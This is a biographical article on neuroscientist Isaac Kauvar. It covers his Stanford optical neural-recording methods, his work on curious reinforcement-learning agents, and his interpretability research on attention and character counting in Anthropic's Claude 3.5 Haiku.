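# Isaac Kauvar: from Stanford neuroscience to interpretability research at Anthropic

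## What did Kauvar study and build at Stanford before he turned to AI?

Isaac Kauvar is an engineer and neuroscientist who works on the internals of Claude, the family of language models that the AI company Anthropic develops. At Stanford University he built optical instruments for recording the activity of neurons in mice. He stayed there as a postdoctoral fellow to study curiosity in artificial agents, and then joined Anthropic. Almost all of his research is joint work, and several of his papers name two or more people as equal first authors. In biology, the first author is usually whoever did most of the work.

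### Training and early jobs

Kauvar's first degree at Stanford was in Engineering Physics, with a specialty in photonics, according to his Stanford University profile. On his personal website, he writes that his main interest before imaging and neuroscience was renewable energy, particularly solar energy. He worked with Alberto Salleo at Stanford and at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory on organic semiconductors, carbon-based materials that can be used in solar cells. This work led to two papers that list him as an author. The first, from 2010, is about how the molecules of a polymer arrange themselves in a film. The second, from 2012, is about whether fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, speed up or slow down the damage that light and oxygen do to solar-cell polymers.

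In the summer of 2012 he worked at Apple on the optical layers of liquid crystal displays, which led to a patent on reducing light leakage. He then did a master's degree in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2012–2013, mostly in machine learning, image processing and photography, and in 2014 he was a computational imaging engineer at the camera company Light. Computational imaging, which he later used in his microscope, means designing the lens and the software together, so that the raw image can look odd as long as an algorithm can recover the scene from it.

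He did his PhD, also in electrical engineering, under Karl Deisseroth and Gordon Wetzstein. Deisseroth, a psychiatrist and bioengineer, helped develop optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. He shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for that work with Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel, according to the profile *National Academies*. Wetzstein works on cameras and displays, and Kauvar's papers with him include one on a color display and two on light field imaging, which captures the direction of incoming light as well as its position. In 2019, before finishing his doctorate, Kauvar was an AI resident at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, where he worked mostly on graph neural networks, a kind of machine learning for data made of nodes and links. Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Gordon Wetzstein, Isaac Kauvar (EE PhD candidate), et al create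 technique* (2020) described him as a doctoral candidate in June 2020. By September, Stanford Medicine's *Researchers pinpoint brain circuitry underlying dissociation* (2020) described him as a former graduate student.

### Recording and intervening

When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Experimenters can give neurons the gene for GCaMP, a protein that glows green under blue light when it binds calcium, so a brighter cell is usually a more active one. They can also use genetic switches to confine the protein to one type of neuron, which is the main advantage over electrodes. Electrodes detect electrical impulses directly and with far better timing, but they do not readily show which type of cell produced them.

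*Multiregion neuronal activity* (Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth, 2022), a review on which Timothy Machado and Kauvar are equal first authors, describes a trade-off in recording with light. An experimenter who wants more field of view, speed or resolution generally has to give up some of another. The simplest approach is to flood the surface of the brain with blue light and film it. A camera captures the whole field at once, at up to hundreds of frames a second. But tissue scatters light, and cells above and below the plane of focus glow too, so one pixel typically mixes the activity of thousands of neurons. Two-photon microscopy avoids this blur by exciting the protein only at a tiny focal spot. It can resolve single cells, but the microscope has to sweep the spot across the tissue, and the wider the area, the fewer sweeps it can make per second.

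These methods only record, and a recording can show only that activity in some cells correlates with a behavior. Both might result from something else, such as arousal. To find out whether the cells cause the behavior, the experimenter has to intervene by changing their activity and seeing whether the behavior changes. Optogenetics does this with light-sensitive proteins. One makes neurons fire under blue light, and another silences them under yellow light. Deleting a gene in one small region also works, but more slowly. Interventions can force cells into patterns that never occur naturally, so in a good experiment, researchers record first and then try to reproduce or remove what they found.

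### Fiber photometry

Many brain regions of interest lie too deep for a camera over the skull. Fiber photometry reaches them with an optical fiber that collects the combined glow of a chosen group of neurons. It records this glow as a single number that changes over time, without any spatial detail. Gunaydin, Grosenick and colleagues (2014) introduced the method under that name in *Natural Neural Projection Dynamics Underlying Social Behavior*. Lisa Gunaydin, Logan Grosenick, Joel Finkelstein and Kauvar are the paper's equal first authors. According to Grosenick Lab's *Isaac Kauvar, Ph.D*, Kauvar and Grosenick co-led the technique's development.

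The device has one fiber, 400 micrometers across, implanted in the brain. The fiber carries blue laser light in and green fluorescence back out, and a color-selective mirror sends the green light to a detector. Because the signal is faint, a chopper makes the laser light flicker at a known rate, and an amplifier keeps only the part of the signal that flickers at that rate. Earlier groups had recorded calcium signals through fibers, but from the bodies of neurons. This design was sensitive enough to record from axons, the long, thin extensions through which neurons reach other regions. Researchers could therefore record from one pathway out of a region instead of everything in it.

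They used it on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in reward. They first tested it by letting mice lick sugar water. Fluorescence rose by an average of 68% at its peak, and did not rise in control mice whose neurons carried a protein that glows regardless of calcium. Then they put an unfamiliar mouse or object into a female mouse's home cage. The peak response in ten animals was about the same for both (16.4% for the mouse and 13.7% for the object), so the size of the signal did not distinguish social contact from novelty.

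The timing of the activity differed between mice and objects. Activity was highest when the animal approached or investigated another mouse, whereas with an object it was highest during withdrawal in 92% of the video clips scored. A larger peak during one social encounter also predicted a shorter wait before the next, while for objects it weakly predicted a longer wait. Both the signal and the animal's interest in the visitor fade over a five-minute visit, which alone could have produced the social correlation, but a statistical analysis attributed only about a quarter of the effect to elapsed time.

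Because that analysis relied on recordings, the team also stimulated the neurons. Bursts of blue light every five seconds made mice spend more time with an unfamiliar mouse, and silencing the same cells made them spend less. Neither intervention changed the time they spent with an object. Both social effects were narrowly significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04), with 10 to 18 mice in each group. Further experiments traced the social effect to the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, and to one type of dopamine receptor there.

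### COSMOS

Fiber photometry records one signal per fiber, and Kauvar's next projects aimed to cover more of the brain. He co-authored a 2016 paper that extended the recording to several brain sites at once, and in 2017 he and William Allen were equal first authors of a *Neuron* paper on imaging the top of the mouse cortex while the animals performed a task. In his dissertation, *Panoptic imaging of distributed neuronal dynamics*, Kauvar (2020) sums up the 2017 result as evidence that engagement in a goal-directed task shows up across the cortex, with different dynamics in different cell types. The 2017 imaging was far too coarse to resolve individual neurons.

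COSMOS (cortical observation by synchronous multifocal optical sampling) is a microscope method for filming activity across the top of a mouse's cortex at close to the scale of single cells. *Cortical Observation by Synchronous Multifocal Optical Sampling Reveals Widespread Population Encoding* (Kauvar, Machado and colleagues, 2020) describes the method; Kauvar and Machado are equal first authors. Because the cortex is curved, a lens that focuses on the middle leaves the sides blurred. Narrowing the aperture brings more into focus but lets in less light, and the experimenters could not compensate with brighter illumination, because at around 500 milliwatts per square centimeter the mice were at greater risk of burst blood vessels.

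They solved this by placing two small lenses side by side behind the main one, with focal planes about 0.6 millimeters apart. Each lens projects an image onto half of a single camera sensor, so every frame contains one picture focused on the middle of the cortex and one focused on the sides. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop an inexpensive technique to show how decisions light up* compares the arrangement to bifocal glasses. Software finds individual sources of flickering light in each picture and keeps those from whichever picture is sharper at that spot. The system covers a square centimeter at about 30 frames a second and found nearly twice as many sources as an ordinary microscope of the same kind that collects equal light. It cost about $40,000, including $30,000 for the camera.

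Kauvar and his colleagues tested how close COSMOS comes to recording single cells by using a known property of the mouse visual cortex, where neighboring neurons prefer stripes at different angles. If a source mixes several neurons, their preferences blur together. Among sources that responded to the stripes, 14% were sharply selective under COSMOS, against 68% in two-photon recordings from the same three mice. Simulated mixtures of cells matched the COSMOS figures if each source came from between one and 15 neurons. The researchers therefore warn against treating a source as a single neuron without checking.

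To test the method, they trained mice to lick one of three waterspouts after smelling a "go" odor and to hold still after another odor. Only one spout gave a full reward at a time, and it changed every 15 to 20 trials. No cue indicated which spout it was, so a mouse had to remember where the last rewards had come from. Four mice did the task under the microscope, with an average of 1,195 sources per mouse.

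In each mouse, about 78% of the sources carried some information about whether and where the animal was licking. A linear decoder, which adds up the activity of many sources with fixed weights, could identify the direction of a lick frame by frame. It performed well above chance even with sources from only one region, including the visual cortex, though the mice could see nothing relevant to the task. Activity in the two seconds before the odor also predicted which spout the mouse was about to favor. Under a stricter statistical control, this prediction held for every region except the parietal cortex.

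A decoder can show that a brain region contains information, but not that the brain uses it there. Kauvar and his coauthors suggest that local areas may each contribute something to a plan that the motor cortex assembles, or that the motor cortex may make the plan and broadcast it. They also could not rule out a role for the mouse's body, because video of the face alone, before any lick, predicted the choice from small movements of the mouth and whiskers. These movements could result from the planning activity or help the mouse remember the spout. Inhibiting several regions with light gave what they call only potential evidence that non-motor areas matter for carrying out the plan.

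When they averaged the recordings over all trials of the same type, they also found strong correlations between sources far apart on the cortex. In the raw recordings, correlations fell off much more sharply with distance. Neurons across the cortex thus followed the same broad pattern of activity during a trial, but their moment-to-moment activity was correlated mainly with that of nearby neurons.

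### Ketamine and dissociation

Recording from many regions at once is also useful when researchers don't know which region to look in. Dissociation is a state in which a person feels detached from their surroundings, their body or their sense of self. Trauma, epilepsy and drugs such as ketamine can cause it. In *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020) searched for its basis in the brain by filming the cortex of mice on ketamine. Sam Vesuna and Kauvar are equal first authors. According to the contribution statement, they together performed all the mouse experiments, analyzed all the datasets and made all the figures, with colleagues contributing to the electrode recordings. Other members of the team collected the human data.

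Within two minutes of a dose too small to anesthetize, a slow rhythm of one to three cycles per second appeared in the retrosplenial cortex, a region toward the back of the brain near the midline. It appeared in none of the other cortical regions imaged, and it faded after about 45 minutes. Phencyclidine (PCP), another dissociative drug, produced the same rhythm, while LSD and a sedative did not. Closer imaging located the rhythm in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. Simultaneous electrode recordings from many regions showed that the retrosplenial cortex became less synchronized with most of the brain but more closely coupled to parts of the thalamus, a relay structure beneath the cortex.

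A mouse cannot report feeling detached, so Kauvar and his colleagues looked for a behavioral sign of detachment. They put mice on a plate heated to 55°C. A mouse normally flicks its paw, which is a reflex, and then licks it, which they took as a sign that the heat bothers the animal. At ketamine doses of 25 milligrams per kilogram or more, the mice still flicked their paws but stopped licking them. At 13 milligrams per kilogram, they licked as usual and the rhythm did not appear.

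They then tested whether the rhythm causes the change. In mice without ketamine, they used light to drive layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex at two cycles per second. These mice licked less than mice without the light-sensitive proteins, and driving another cortical region the same way had no such effect. The most important comparison is with mice that got the same total light at irregular intervals, because only that comparison distinguishes the effect of the rhythm from the effect of disturbing the region. That difference in licking was not significant (p = 0.20, with seven mice in each group). Rhythmic and irregular light did differ significantly in another test, which measured how much mice struggled when hung by the tail (p = 0.038). The rhythm did not reduce social interaction, although ketamine does.

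Weakening the rhythm gave clearer evidence. HCN1 is a channel in the cell membrane that can act as a pacemaker for rhythmic firing. When the researchers disabled its gene only in the retrosplenial cortex, ketamine produced a much weaker rhythm and the mice licked their paws again, even though the drug was still acting everywhere else in the brain. Disabling part of the NMDA receptor, ketamine's main target, in the same region weakened the rhythm less and did not restore the licking.

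The human evidence comes from one epilepsy patient at Stanford whose seizures began with a feeling of dissociation and who already had electrodes in the brain for diagnosis. Before seizures, a rhythm of about 3.4 cycles per second appeared in the deep posteromedial cortex, the closest human counterpart of the mouse region. Brief electrical stimulation of the sites with this rhythm brought on the feeling in 11 of 13 attempts. Stimulation elsewhere in the cortex did so once in 105 attempts, and sham stimulation once in 26. The patient compared the feeling to being a pilot who has been forced out of the seat but can still see the instruments.

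This result is striking, but it comes from one person with epilepsy. The researchers note that similar stimulation in people without epilepsy does not cause dissociation. Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021), in *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, add that the current alternated at 50 cycles per second, so a slow rhythm may not be necessary for the experience. The original researchers had acknowledged that such stimulation might trigger a slow rhythm in epileptic tissue, but they tested no other frequency.

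The critics' other main objection is to the dose. The smallest dose that worked in mice corresponds to two or three milligrams per kilogram in people, whereas human studies of dissociation typically use less than one. The rhythm may therefore be a sign of a lowered level of consciousness, as similar rhythms are in some seizures. However, the mice still walked, responded to stimuli and righted themselves when turned over, and the 2020 paper cites reports of strong dissociation in people at the equivalent dose. Grent-'t-Jong and colleagues also point out that human studies have linked dissociation to other brain rhythms and to a much wider network of regions.

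Later recordings from inside the human brain partly supported the finding. *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol* reports that low doses of ketamine produce a rhythm of three cycles per second in the posteromedial cortex. A review of trauma and epilepsy research, *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*, interprets this result and the mouse work as a sign that the two species share a mechanism. But in the ketamine study, the anesthetic propofol also produced the rhythm, and the researchers detected no dissociation with it. They attribute this to propofol making people unconscious, which would override any feeling of detachment. If they are right, the rhythm could still be part of how dissociation arises, but detecting it would not be enough to show that a person is dissociating.

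## What did he learn from comparing curious AI agents with mice?

As a postdoctoral fellow, Kauvar worked in the lab of Nick Haber, an assistant professor in Stanford's Graduate School of Education who studies curiosity in artificial agents. He and his colleagues gave mice and an AI agent the same simple task and found that the agent was far slower to investigate a new object. They traced much of the problem to how the agent reused its stored experiences, and sped the agent up more than sixfold by changing which experiences it learned from.

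### The fellowships

In 2021 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute gave Kauvar an award for interdisciplinary postdoctoral research. His sponsors were Haber and Karl Deisseroth, one of his two PhD advisers. *Dissecting curious exploration with self-supervised machine learning*, the project summary, says Kauvar would first compare models of curiosity in artificial agents, using tasks that also work for rodents. The results would then help him design experiments to record neurons in curious animals. He thought that understanding the reward in seeking information might help with education, and perhaps with treating depression and ADHD.

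He also held a fellowship from the Life Sciences Research Foundation, a charity that finds a sponsor for each of its fellows and names the fellowship after the sponsor. Kauvar's sponsor was Merck. These fellowships are hard to get. In 2025, the charity chose 22 fellows from 606 applicants, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). During his fellowship, Kauvar also worked at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York with Logan Grosenick, his earlier collaborator on fiber photometry, according to Grosenick Lab.

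*Interaction modeling with multiplex attention* (2022), on which Kauvar is second author, presents a method for predicting how several agents will move and working out how they influence each other. Though it dates from these years, the paper has little to do with curiosity.

### Reinforcement learning and curiosity

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. Sometimes it also gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent gets on average, with later rewards counting for less.

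Model-free agents learn a policy directly from experience. Model-based agents also have a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next in the environment. Kauvar and his colleagues used Dreamer, a series of model-based agents that learn from images. Dreamer cycles through three steps:

1. It acts in the environment and stores what happened in a memory buffer.
2. It trains its world model on experiences drawn from the buffer at random. This is experience replay.
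3. It trains its policy on imagined sequences, which the world model generates from stored starting points.

Dreamer does much of its training on experience simulated by its world model, so it needs less real experience than a model-free agent. But if the world model is wrong about something, the policy trains on wrong predictions.

When an environment offers little or no reward, researchers can add an internal reward for curiosity, which the agent gets for reaching situations that are new or hard to predict. Plan2Explore, a curious version of Dreamer, has ten small networks that each predict what comes next. The more their predictions disagree, the larger the reward, so the agent seeks out parts of the environment it has not yet learned to predict.

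### A mouse, an agent and a ball

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, first checked how mice respond to a new object. They let five mice explore a white box, a foot on each side, that had a small pink rubber ball in it from the start. In a second condition, also with five mice, they added the ball after ten minutes. Mice in the second condition took less time to touch the ball five and ten times, presumably because it stood out in a place they already knew.

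The agent, Plan2Explore, explored a simulated arena with black walls, and its only reward was curiosity. After 500,000 steps, a magenta ball appeared near the center. The agent had never encountered that color and could push the ball, so the ball should have been the most interesting thing in the arena. Yet the agent took about 370,000 more steps to touch it five times, ten times as long as when the ball was there from the start. This was the opposite of what the mice did. In *AI Agents that “Self-Reflect” Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Kauvar said the team had not expected this.

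The agent had observed the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its world model still predicted it badly. The researchers blamed random replay. When the ball appeared, the buffer already held 500,000 steps from the empty arena. Even if the ball had been in view for all of the next 50,000 steps, it would have appeared in only 9% of the stored experiences. The world model therefore trained mostly on the empty arena, which it could already predict. Without a good model of the ball, the agent was slow to learn how to approach it, so it collected little new information about it.

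As a test, they emptied the buffer when the ball appeared, and the agent reached the ball much sooner. They ran this version only twice, but the result fits the explanation. Emptying the buffer is not a practical solution, though, because the agent would have to know when its environment had changed, and it could forget what it had learned.

### Curious Replay

Curious Replay keeps the old experiences but changes how often the agent trains on each one. Most earlier work used curiosity to choose actions, while Curious Replay uses it to choose which experiences to learn from. As Kauvar told Stanford HAI, "we want to choose what to think about, more or less". Kauvar wrote the paper with Chris Doyle, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, Linqi Zhou and Haber, and he and Doyle are equal first authors.

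Each stored experience is one step: an image, the action the agent took, the reward and the next image. A new experience enters the buffer with a very high priority, 100,000, so that the agent is likely to train on it soon. The agent then draws a batch of experiences, each with a probability proportional to its priority, and trains both the world model and the policy with them. Afterwards, it gives each experience in the batch a new priority:

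p = c × β^v + (|L| + ε)^α

Here v is the number of times the agent had already trained on the experience, L is the loss, which measures how badly the world model predicted it, and ε is a small constant. The first term shrinks with each replay because β is less than one. The second term grows with the loss. The default settings are c = 10,000, β = 0.7, α = 0.7 and ε = 0.01.

Suppose the buffer holds two experiences, with made-up losses. In one, the ball is in view, v is 2 and the loss is 1,000, so the priority is 10,000 × 0.7² + 1,000.01^0.7, or about 4,900 + 126 = 5,026. The other shows a bare wall, v is 20 and the loss is 100, so the priority is about 8 + 25 = 33. The agent is therefore about 150 times as likely to train on the ball. If v later reaches 20 for the ball and its loss has not changed, its priority falls to about 134. That is still four times the wall's priority, because the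 model predicts the ball worse.

Curious agents can get stuck watching pure noise, because it never becomes predictable. Kauvar and colleagues argue that this known problem is less serious for Curious Replay, because the priority affects only how the model is fitted to data the agent has already collected. When they gave a simulated walking robot a background that changed at random at every step, Curious Replay did as well as ordinary replay.

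In the ball experiment, the agent with Curious Replay reached its fifth contact after about 50,000 steps instead of 370,000. At the paper's conversion of 0.03 seconds per step, that is 25 minutes instead of about three hours. Both terms of the formula mattered, since the agent took 220,000 steps with only the first and 180,000 with only the second. The researchers had tuned the settings on this same task, which could make the result look better than it is, but every setting they tried beat ordinary replay.

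Even so, the agent did not behave like a mouse. It now reached a ball added later about as fast as one present from the start, whereas mice reach the added ball faster. Experience replay was inspired by the hippocampus, a brain region that reactivates the day's experiences during sleep. If brains use something like Curious Replay, they should replay recent or surprising experiences more often, and the paper cites recordings from rats that have begun to show this.

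### Crafter, then and now

The team also tested the method on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The agent has to survive and work through 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. To collect iron, for example, it needs a stone pickaxe, and to make that it first needs a wooden one. The score is the geometric mean of the success rates, so an agent cannot make up for missing the hard achievements by repeating the easy ones.

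DreamerV3, then the best agent on Crafter, had a published score of 14.5%. With Curious Replay, it averaged 19.4% over ten runs, a record in 2023. Humans scored around 50%. Curious Replay also reduced the number of steps DreamerV3 needed to reach a 1% success rate at making a stone pickaxe from 745,000 to 244,000.

Curiosity accounts for only part of this gain. An older method, which favors experiences where the agent misjudged its future reward, raised DreamerV3's score to 17.0%. The gain was also much smaller on the previous version of the agent, DreamerV2, which scored 12.0% with Curious Replay at its default settings and 11.7% without it. Across 20 standard control tasks in unchanging environments, Curious Replay hardly changed DreamerV3's average score, but it roughly doubled the score for making a four-legged robot walk and cut the score for swinging up a pole with only occasional rewards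 by more than half.

Agents have since passed humans on this benchmark. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) presented the first method to outperform human experts within 10 million steps, and it completed all 22 achievements at least once. On Craftax-classic, a version of the same game, the agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) earned 69.7% of the possible reward after one million steps, compared with 65.0% for humans and 53.2% for DreamerV3. These percentages measure reward, so they are not comparable with the 19.4%.

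### Recording from an artificial agent

Comparing behavior shows that an agent differs from a mouse, but not what happens inside the agent. In the workshop paper *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023) studied Plan2Explore as neuroscientists study an animal, by observing its behavior and recording its internal activity. They used two simulated environments modeled on animal experiments, the new-object task and a labyrinth.

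In the labyrinth, the agent behaved like animals in some ways but explored much less efficiently than mice. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports that thirsty mice learned the way to water deep inside a maze after only a few rewards, and that simple navigation rules accounted for their efficient exploration.

In the new-object task, Kauvar and his colleagues found axes in the activity of the agent's network that tracked how close the agent was to the ball. An axis is a weighted sum of the activity of many units, and researchers could estimate the distance from that sum. *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents*, another version of the abstract, also reports axes that tracked the ball's color. The method is similar to the linear decoder that Kauvar had used on COSMOS recordings. It has the same limit, because finding information in the network's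 activity does not show that the agent uses it to decide where to go.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* uses methods from neuroscience and animal behavior research to study model-free agents that forage in a virtual world with predators. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) compares model-based exploration in a virtual zebrafish with the behavior and whole-brain activity of real fish.

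### Ignoring distractions

Curious Replay trains the world model more on what it predicts badly, whether or not that matters for the task. In *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024), Miles Hutson, Kauvar and Haber worked on the related problem of details that are easy to predict but useless, such as the movement of one's own shadow. Dreamer's world model learns by reconstructing images in which every pixel counts equally, so it can reduce its error by learning an intricate background and have little capacity left for the agent's own body.

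Their method weights each pixel by its importance to the policy. It calculates a gradient, which measures how much the agent's chosen action would change if that pixel changed slightly. Interpretability researchers use the same calculation to find which parts of an image influenced a model's output. Gradients for single pixels are noisy, so the method uses an existing image model to divide the picture into objects and gives every pixel the average weight of its object. It then mixes in a small uniform weight so that the world model still learns the rest of the scene, which may matter once the policy improves.

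The last component deals with distractions that the agent causes itself. A small network predicts the agent's previous action from the encoded image, and training pushes the image encoder to make this prediction harder. The agent doesn't lose this information, because the world model receives the action separately. The idea comes from efference copies, signals that an animal's brain uses to cancel out sensations caused by the animal's own movements.

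For the main test, the team filled the background with grids of randomly colored squares. The agent's last action and the time elapsed determined which of 2,500 grids appeared, so the background was complex but completely predictable. The table gives average scores over three runs on two tasks: making a simulated cheetah run and making a one-legged robot stand. DrQv2 is a model-free agent.

| Agent | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, distracting | One-legged robot, plain | One-legged robot, distracting |
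|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 | 867 | 5 |
| Policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 | 866 | 129 |
| DrQv2 | 736 | 565 | 753 | 210 |

With the distracting background, policy-shaped prediction did better than DreamerV3 and three other model-based agents designed to resist distractions. But DrQv2, which has no world model for the background to interfere with, scored higher on both tasks. The average of 129 for the one-legged robot is misleading, because the robot learned to stand in only one of the three runs.

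Much of the improvement came from the part that hides the agent's previous action. On its own, it raised DreamerV3's score on the distracting cheetah task from 158 to 324, probably because the previous action partly determined the background in this test. The gain might be smaller with other distractions. In a separate test with ordinary video as the background, policy-shaped prediction beat DreamerV3 on both tasks, but on each, another model-based agent did better.

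Hutson and colleagues note that the method assumes each pixel belongs to a single object, and that dividing images into objects takes a lot of computing power during training. They had only early evidence that the agent can adapt when its task changes. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes a newer approach, a version of Dreamer that predicts a compact internal summary of the next moment instead of its pixels. It matches the image-reconstructing version on Crafter.

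## When did he join Anthropic, and what has he helped to find about circuits and geometry in Claude?

Kauvar had joined Anthropic by July 2025, though the company has not announced the exact date. That year he co-authored two papers on the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The first explains why the model draws information from some words in a text and not others. The second explains how it works out where a line of text should end.

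### The move

His earliest known Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is dated July 31, 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a large study from the same team in March, does not list him as an author. He may have joined between the two, but he could easily have joined shortly before March, too late to contribute to a paper that was nearly finished.

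Other sources do not establish when he joined. Kauvar's website still described him as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow in November 2025. Stanford University and Haber's group, the Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab, still did in May 2026. These descriptions are probably out of date, since both 2025 papers list Anthropic as the authors' only affiliation. Anthropic's page for its interpretability team does not name the members, and Kauvar's job title does not appear to be public. He was still publishing with the team in June 2026.

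He is the third of eleven authors on the July paper and the third of seven on the October paper. Neither paper marks him as a core contributor or states who did what, so his part in the work is unknown.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Claude is a transformer, a network with many layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately.

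The individual numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore use sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many are active for a recognisable concept, such as bananas. To build a probe, the researcher instead chooses a quantity first, then fits a direction or a simple classifier to predict it from the activations, much like the decoders Kauvar had used on mouse recordings.

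As with those decoders, researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information. They can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, then check whether its behavior changes. Steering serves the same purpose as optogenetics in mice.

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and which influenced the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation built from features, so they could follow each feature's influence from layer to layer.

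### Why a head attends where it does

At each token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to these weights. The early attribution graphs took the weights as given. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called explaining the weights the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

For example, one prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The old graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, which showed that the model copied the name but not why it chose that name.

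Kamath and colleagues found the reason by breaking down the attention score, the number from which the head calculates each weight. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query, which is the current token, and the key, which is the token the head might attend to. If each residual stream is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + remaining terms

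Here qᵢ is the activity of feature i at the query position, kⱼ is the activity of feature j at the key position, and the vectors dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of the two features. The matrix W is specific to the head and determines whether a pair of features raises or lowers the score. The remaining terms come from a constant bias and from whatever the features don't capture.

Suppose a "yellow" feature has an activity of 2 at the query, a "banana" feature has one of 3 at the key, and the part in brackets is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. If the part in brackets were −0.5, the pair would subtract 3. The researchers call these contributions QK attributions, for query and key, and list them by size to see which pairs affected the score most.

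They also needed to know which heads were responsible for each link in a graph. Information can pass between features many layers apart through an enormous number of chains of heads. They avoided this problem by identifying features at every layer, so each link spans only one layer and they could calculate each head's share of it. The disadvantage is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, which makes the results more specific to the prompt.

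In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for an aunt.

### Is a banana yellow?

In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

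They found two groups of heads that compare the color with the banana directly. "Concordance heads" attend from the color to the banana when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. The "banana" and "yellow" features together raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" did the reverse. The concordance heads activated a feature for plausible properties of things, which led to "Yes". The discordance heads activated a feature for discordant statements, which led to "No".

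To check this, the researchers kept the yellow prompt but strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to the banana, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse, perhaps because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one of them is enough to make it wrong.

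The same heads seem to check simple arithmetic. Given 18 + 5 = 23, the model had a feature for numbers that are five apart, and the heads compared this feature with the 5 in the question. The model did not clearly compute the sum first. It is still unknown how many other kinds of statement these heads can check.

The method explains individual scores, but a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others. A full explanation may have to include why the head did not attend elsewhere, and researchers still have to look for that by hand. The features also miss part of the activations. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the team found that heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace how the model had identified the correct answer because the features did not capture enough of the activations.

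Anthropic later built this kind of analysis into *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool for studying attention heads. The tool can split a link between two tokens into the pairs of features behind it, according to the public version of its code, *headvis*.

### A preschooler's square root

Kauvar is the only author of a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), so his own work is easier to identify there. He told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

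The attribution graph led from "preschool student" to features for preschool-age children, then to features for playing the role of a child, and finally to "I don't know". The prompt did not mention an age or use the word "child". Strengthening just one of the role-playing features made the model say it was five when asked its age.

A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the "preschooler" answered, and strengthening it there made a refusal more likely. The note is about a single prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

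### Counting characters

Emails, computer code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Unlike a person, a language model can't see the edge of the page, and the tokens it receives come with no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

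In the main example, each line can hold 50 characters. The current line already has 42, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the period after it. It does not fit, so the right prediction is a newline, the token that starts a new line, and the model gives it a probability of 79%.

The model first has to count the characters so far in the current line. Each token's input vector reflects the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by about four, the typical length of a token, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

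The researchers found ten features that represent the count, each active over a different range. On the last word of the example, one feature covering roughly 35 to 55 characters was active together with one covering 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count rises.

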